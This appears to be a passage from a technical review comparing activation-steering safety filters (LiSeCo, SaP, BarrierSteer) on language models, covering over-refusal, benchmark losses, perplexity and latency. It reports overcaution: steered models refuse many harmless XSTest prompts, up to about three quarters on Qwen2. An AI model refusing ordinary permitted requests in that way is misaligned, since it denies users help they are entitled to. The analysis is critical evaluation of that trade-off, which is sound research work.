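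Testing a steered model only on MMLU can miss large side effects. Tran and colleagues steered Qwen2-1.5B at α = 1 with the version of BarrierSteer that uses only the two most violated barriers. MMLU accuracy was 54.3%, only 1.4 points below the unsteered model's, but the steered model refused 74.3% of XSTest's harmless prompts and solved only 8.0% of the GSM8K problems.

### LiSeCo and the choice of layers

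LiSeCo's effect on fluency depends heavily on which layers it corrects. The table shows the average perplexity of the replies in the English-to-Spanish test.

| Layers corrected | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 10.6 | 10.2 | 16.2 |
| Middle only | 9.0 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Last only | 8.6 | 10.6 | 7.8 |
| All before the eighth | 14.1 | 10.7 | 19.5 |
| Eighth onwards | 11.0 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
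| All | 21.5 | 10.4 | 41.8 |

Correcting all layers, rather than only the eighth onward, doubled Llama's perplexity and more than tripled Mistral's, without producing more Spanish. Cheng and Amo Alonso suggest that the first layers are still building a representation of the input's meaning, so correcting them disturbs everything later layers build on that representation.

The table has no row for the unsteered models, so the nearest substitute is the last-layer correction, which rarely switched the language. Starting at the eighth layer instead raised Mistral's perplexity from 7.8 to 11.8. Some of this increase may come from the switch to Spanish, which the scoring model could find harder to predict than English. On Gemma, however, the average probability of Spanish doubled while the perplexity stayed at 10.6.

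A filter should also leave harmless text alone. Half the prompts in the toxicity and sentiment tests led to acceptable text without steering, and on these LiSeCo preserved the original safety scores and perplexity. Activation addition and the prompted instruction-tuned models made the text less natural, as did AcT to a lesser extent. LiSeCo's result fits its design, since it acts only on states its probes flag, but the toxicity test had only 80 to 93 prompts per model that needed no steering.

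Cheng and Amo Alonso report only perplexity as a measure of text quality and leave benchmark performance to future work, so their experiments don't show whether LiSeCo makes a model reason worse.

### SaP and incoherent replies

SaP changed MMLU accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points on the three models tested. But Chen and colleagues observed that it can make replies incoherent under many attacks, especially on Ministral.

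Neither of their main measures would show whether the model answers attacks with nonsense. The attack success rate includes only harmful replies, so nonsense counts as a successful defence, and MMLU contains no attacks. They don't report how many blocked attacks ended in nonsense, so it's unclear how much of the fall in Ministral's attack success rate came from sensible refusals.

Nonsense in reply to an attacker may be acceptable. It matters more if ordinary users get it too, and the "Sorry" variant suggested that Ministral's polytope flags many harmless tokens. The MMLU result shows that correcting those tokens rarely changes a one-letter answer, but small disturbances have more room to add up in a long reply. However, Chen and colleagues report that Ministral performed as expected on MT-Bench, which requires full replies over several turns. This is better evidence than MMLU that SaP leaves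 normal conversations intact.

The original SaP paper didn't measure over-refusal. When Tran and colleagues re-ran SaP, it raised refusals on XSTest by 5.3 percentage points on Gemma-2-9B and 1.9 on Qwen2, and lowered them by 4.8 on Ministral and 2.9 on Llama2. But their version was also a much weaker defence, so these small changes may not hold for the original.

### BarrierSteer at its chosen settings

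The table compares each model without and with BarrierSteer, at the settings of the main experiment.

| Model | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.0% → 32.0% | 71.9% → 71.9% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.7% → 63.1% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 41.6% → 43.4% | 46.5% → 46.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% → 29.4% | 55.7% → 55.7% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

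The corrections have only small side effects, except on Qwen2's GSM8K performance. The largest increase in over-refusal is on Gemma, which refuses ten more of the 250 prompts.

On Llama2, BarrierSteer was a better choice than the Self-Reminder prompt. The two stopped the adaptive attack about equally well, but Self-Reminder raised over-refusal from 41.6% to 68.0% and cut GSM8K accuracy from 20.9% to 9.6%.

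Tran and colleagues ran four more tests on Gemma, covering instruction following, truthfulness, conversation and graduate-level science questions. BarrierSteer's largest loss was about one percentage point, in instruction following, where directional ablation cut the score from 65.8% to 33.1%. These are good results for BarrierSteer, but they may not carry over to Ministral or Qwen2, because Gemma is one of the two models that tolerate strong steering best.

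### What happens as the strength rises

On some models, raising α modestly makes the side effects increase sharply. The table shows results for the default version of BarrierSteer, which merges the barriers into one.

| α | Qwen2: over-refusal | Qwen2: MMLU | Qwen2: GSM8K | Ministral: over-refusal | Ministral: MMLU | Ministral: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% | 15.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
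| 0.01 | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.1 | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% | 21.0% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| 0.2 | 66.5% | 45.9% | 11.4% | 68.3% | 55.8% | 10.3% |
| 1 | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% | 57.9% | 43.9% | 5.8% |

Qwen2's MMLU accuracy fell from 55.7% to 37.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. On Ministral, doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 more than tripled over-refusal and cut GSM8K accuracy from 62.6% to 10.3%. Results varied widely between training runs at α = 0.2, but the reported spread implies that even the best run scored below 40%.

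Gemma and Llama2 were much less sensitive. At α = 1, Gemma refused 34.2% of the harmless prompts and lost about 7 points on MMLU, while Llama2 refused 49.1% and lost about 2 points. One likely reason is that α multiplies the barrier's value, which has no fixed scale. The same α can therefore produce a small correction in one model and a very large one in another, so an operator can't reuse a setting from a different model.

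On Ministral, over-refusal was lower at α = 1 than at 0.2, although both ability scores were worse. This might be noise, since the runs differed by tens of percentage points. The model might also have become too incoherent to refuse, which XSTest would count as less over-refusal.

Tran and colleagues describe α as a setting that an operator can adjust to favour safety or usefulness. On Qwen2, no value of α balances the two well under adaptive attacks, because the model refuses 69.7% of the harmless prompts at α = 0.3, the value that nearly stops the attacks.

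How the barriers are combined also affects how much performance is lost. On Qwen2 at α = 1, the two-barrier version and the default version, which merges the barriers, both stopped every standard attack and refused about three quarters of XSTest. But MMLU accuracy was 54.3% with two barriers and 37.8% with the default, which had no visible gain in safety. At α = 0.01, the default was the better choice because it stopped more standard attacks and preserved MMLU accuracy equally well.

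Some of the reported performance losses are also less certain than they look. For Gemma at α = 0.2 with the standard merging setting, one table gives a GSM8K accuracy of 73.5% with almost no variation between runs, while another gives 67.4% with a standard deviation of 10.5 points. The two tables appear to use identical settings.

### Why stronger steering leads to more refusals

The training data may explain the refusals. All the examples for these barriers come from replies to harmful requests, so they include no ordinary helpful answers to harmless questions. A safe reply to a harmful request is usually a refusal or a failure to help, so the barriers could learn to classify refusal as safe and compliance as unsafe. A stronger push would then move the model towards refusal whatever the user had asked.

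ReFT-r1, a method trained on the same replies, refused 76.9% of the harmless prompts on Qwen2, which fits this explanation. But on Ministral it refused fewer of them than the unsteered model did, so the data can't fully explain the refusals. A simple way to test the idea would be to add helpful answers to the safe examples. Circuit Breaker already includes a training term that preserves the model's behaviour on benign text.

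### The GSM8K anomaly on Qwen2

Qwen2 solves 24.9% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems without steering but only 13.0% with BarrierSteer, even at the lowest strength. This is a drop of nearly half, while its MMLU score is unchanged. The results for the other methods suggest that something other than the steering caused the drop.

| Method on Qwen2-1.5B | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| No defence | 24.9% |
| Self-Reminder | 31.0% |
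| Circuit Breaker | 26.7% |
| ReFT-r1 | 22.9% |
| Directional ablation | 13.1% |
| BarrierSteer | 13.0% |
| SaP | 12.6% |
| Activation addition | 12.4% |

The last four methods change the hidden state in very different ways. Activation addition and directional ablation change it at every token, while SaP and BarrierSteer change it only at the tokens they flag. The equal drop in arithmetic across all four therefore seems more likely to come from a problem in code they share, such as a different prompt format or an error in handling the key-value cache, than from the methods themselves. ReFT-r1 also edits hidden states during generation, but its arithmetic dropped much less, perhaps because it runs on separate code.

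The correction can still be large when α is tiny, so the low score at α = 0.001 doesn't prove that the code is faulty. BarrierSteer still cancels any drop in the barrier's value since the previous token, and at this setting it cut the success rate of standard attacks on Qwen2 to 0.2%. The other three models show no comparable drop in score at their main settings, so any fault in the code would have to affect Qwen2 in particular.

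Tran and colleagues don't explain the result, and their conclusion that BarrierSteer maintains GSM8K performance is wrong for Qwen2 on the reported numbers. Running the steering code with every correction switched off would show which explanation is right. If the score were still about 13%, then BarrierSteer's corrections would have barely lowered it at low strengths.

Other results also show how much these scores depend on the test setup. Self-Reminder raised Qwen2's GSM8K score by six points, though a reminder to behave responsibly is unlikely to improve arithmetic. Chen and colleagues found that the same kind of prompt lowered MMLU accuracy to 22.9% on both Ministral and Qwen2, but in tests by Tran and colleagues, the same two models scored 63.0% and 55.0% with Self-Reminder. The identical scores in Chen and colleagues' tests are just below chance, which suggests that the models kept giving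 the same letter or that the grading program misread their answers.

### Latency

On Qwen2 with one Nvidia H200 processor, the default version of BarrierSteer took 2.4 milliseconds for each token it corrected. SaP took 191 milliseconds with its usual 100 steps of gradient descent and 140 with a single step.

Tran and colleagues conclude that BarrierSteer is 58 to 79 times faster than SaP. But running SaP for 100 steps instead of 1 adds only 51 milliseconds, or about half a millisecond per step. Most of SaP's time must therefore be spent outside these steps, perhaps on setting up the optimisation for each token. If a more efficient implementation removed that overhead, SaP with 100 steps would take about 51 milliseconds, still some 20 times as long as BarrierSteer.

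For whole replies to plain harmful requests, the gap is smaller, because much of the time goes on running the model itself.

| Method | Time to generate all replies |
|---|---|
| No defence | 35.3 s |
| BarrierSteer | 39.4 s |
| SaP | 102.1 s |

BarrierSteer increased the time by 12%, and SaP nearly tripled it. These figures may understate the added time per token if steering turned long harmful answers into short refusals. They may also overstate the added time for ordinary users, whose requests should trigger fewer corrections. However, BarrierSteer takes extra time even on safe tokens, because it has to evaluate its barriers to determine whether a token is safe.

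The merged version's computation time grows more slowly than the number of barriers. With smaller networks, it took 1.3 milliseconds per token for 4 barriers and 8.8 for 60. Solving for all 60 constraints separately took 275 milliseconds.

Preparation also takes little time. Collecting hidden states for BarrierSteer took 15 to 60 minutes per training run, depending on the model, and training the barriers took another 2 to 10 minutes. Training LiSeCo's probes took about two minutes per layer on a smaller processor.

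### Costs that the experiments leave out

Most of the figures above come from the methods' developers. The outside comparison by Yang and colleagues measured side effects only for adding concepts to replies, so it provides little evidence about the side effects of a filter that intervenes only occasionally.

None of the LiSeCo, SaP or BarrierSteer experiments tested long agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A half-point loss that looks negligible on a benchmark, like Gemma's on GSM8K, could matter much more in these tasks. For example, if a task needs 100 steps in a row to succeed, and steering lowers the success rate of each step from 99.5% to 99%, the chance of finishing the task falls from 61% to 37%.

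Long chains of reasoning raise the same concern, because the filter can intervene by mistake at each token. A GSM8K solution takes a few lines, while current models may write thousands of tokens before answering.

Corrections may also affect some users more than others, which averages don't show. A nurse who asks about overdoses or a security engineer who asks about malware will probably trigger a safety filter more often than other users. Tran and colleagues warn that learned barriers could affect harmless users and topics unevenly, but they give no breakdown by topic or profession. They also measured speed with one conversation at a time. Commercial services process many together, so a slow correction in one could delay the rest.
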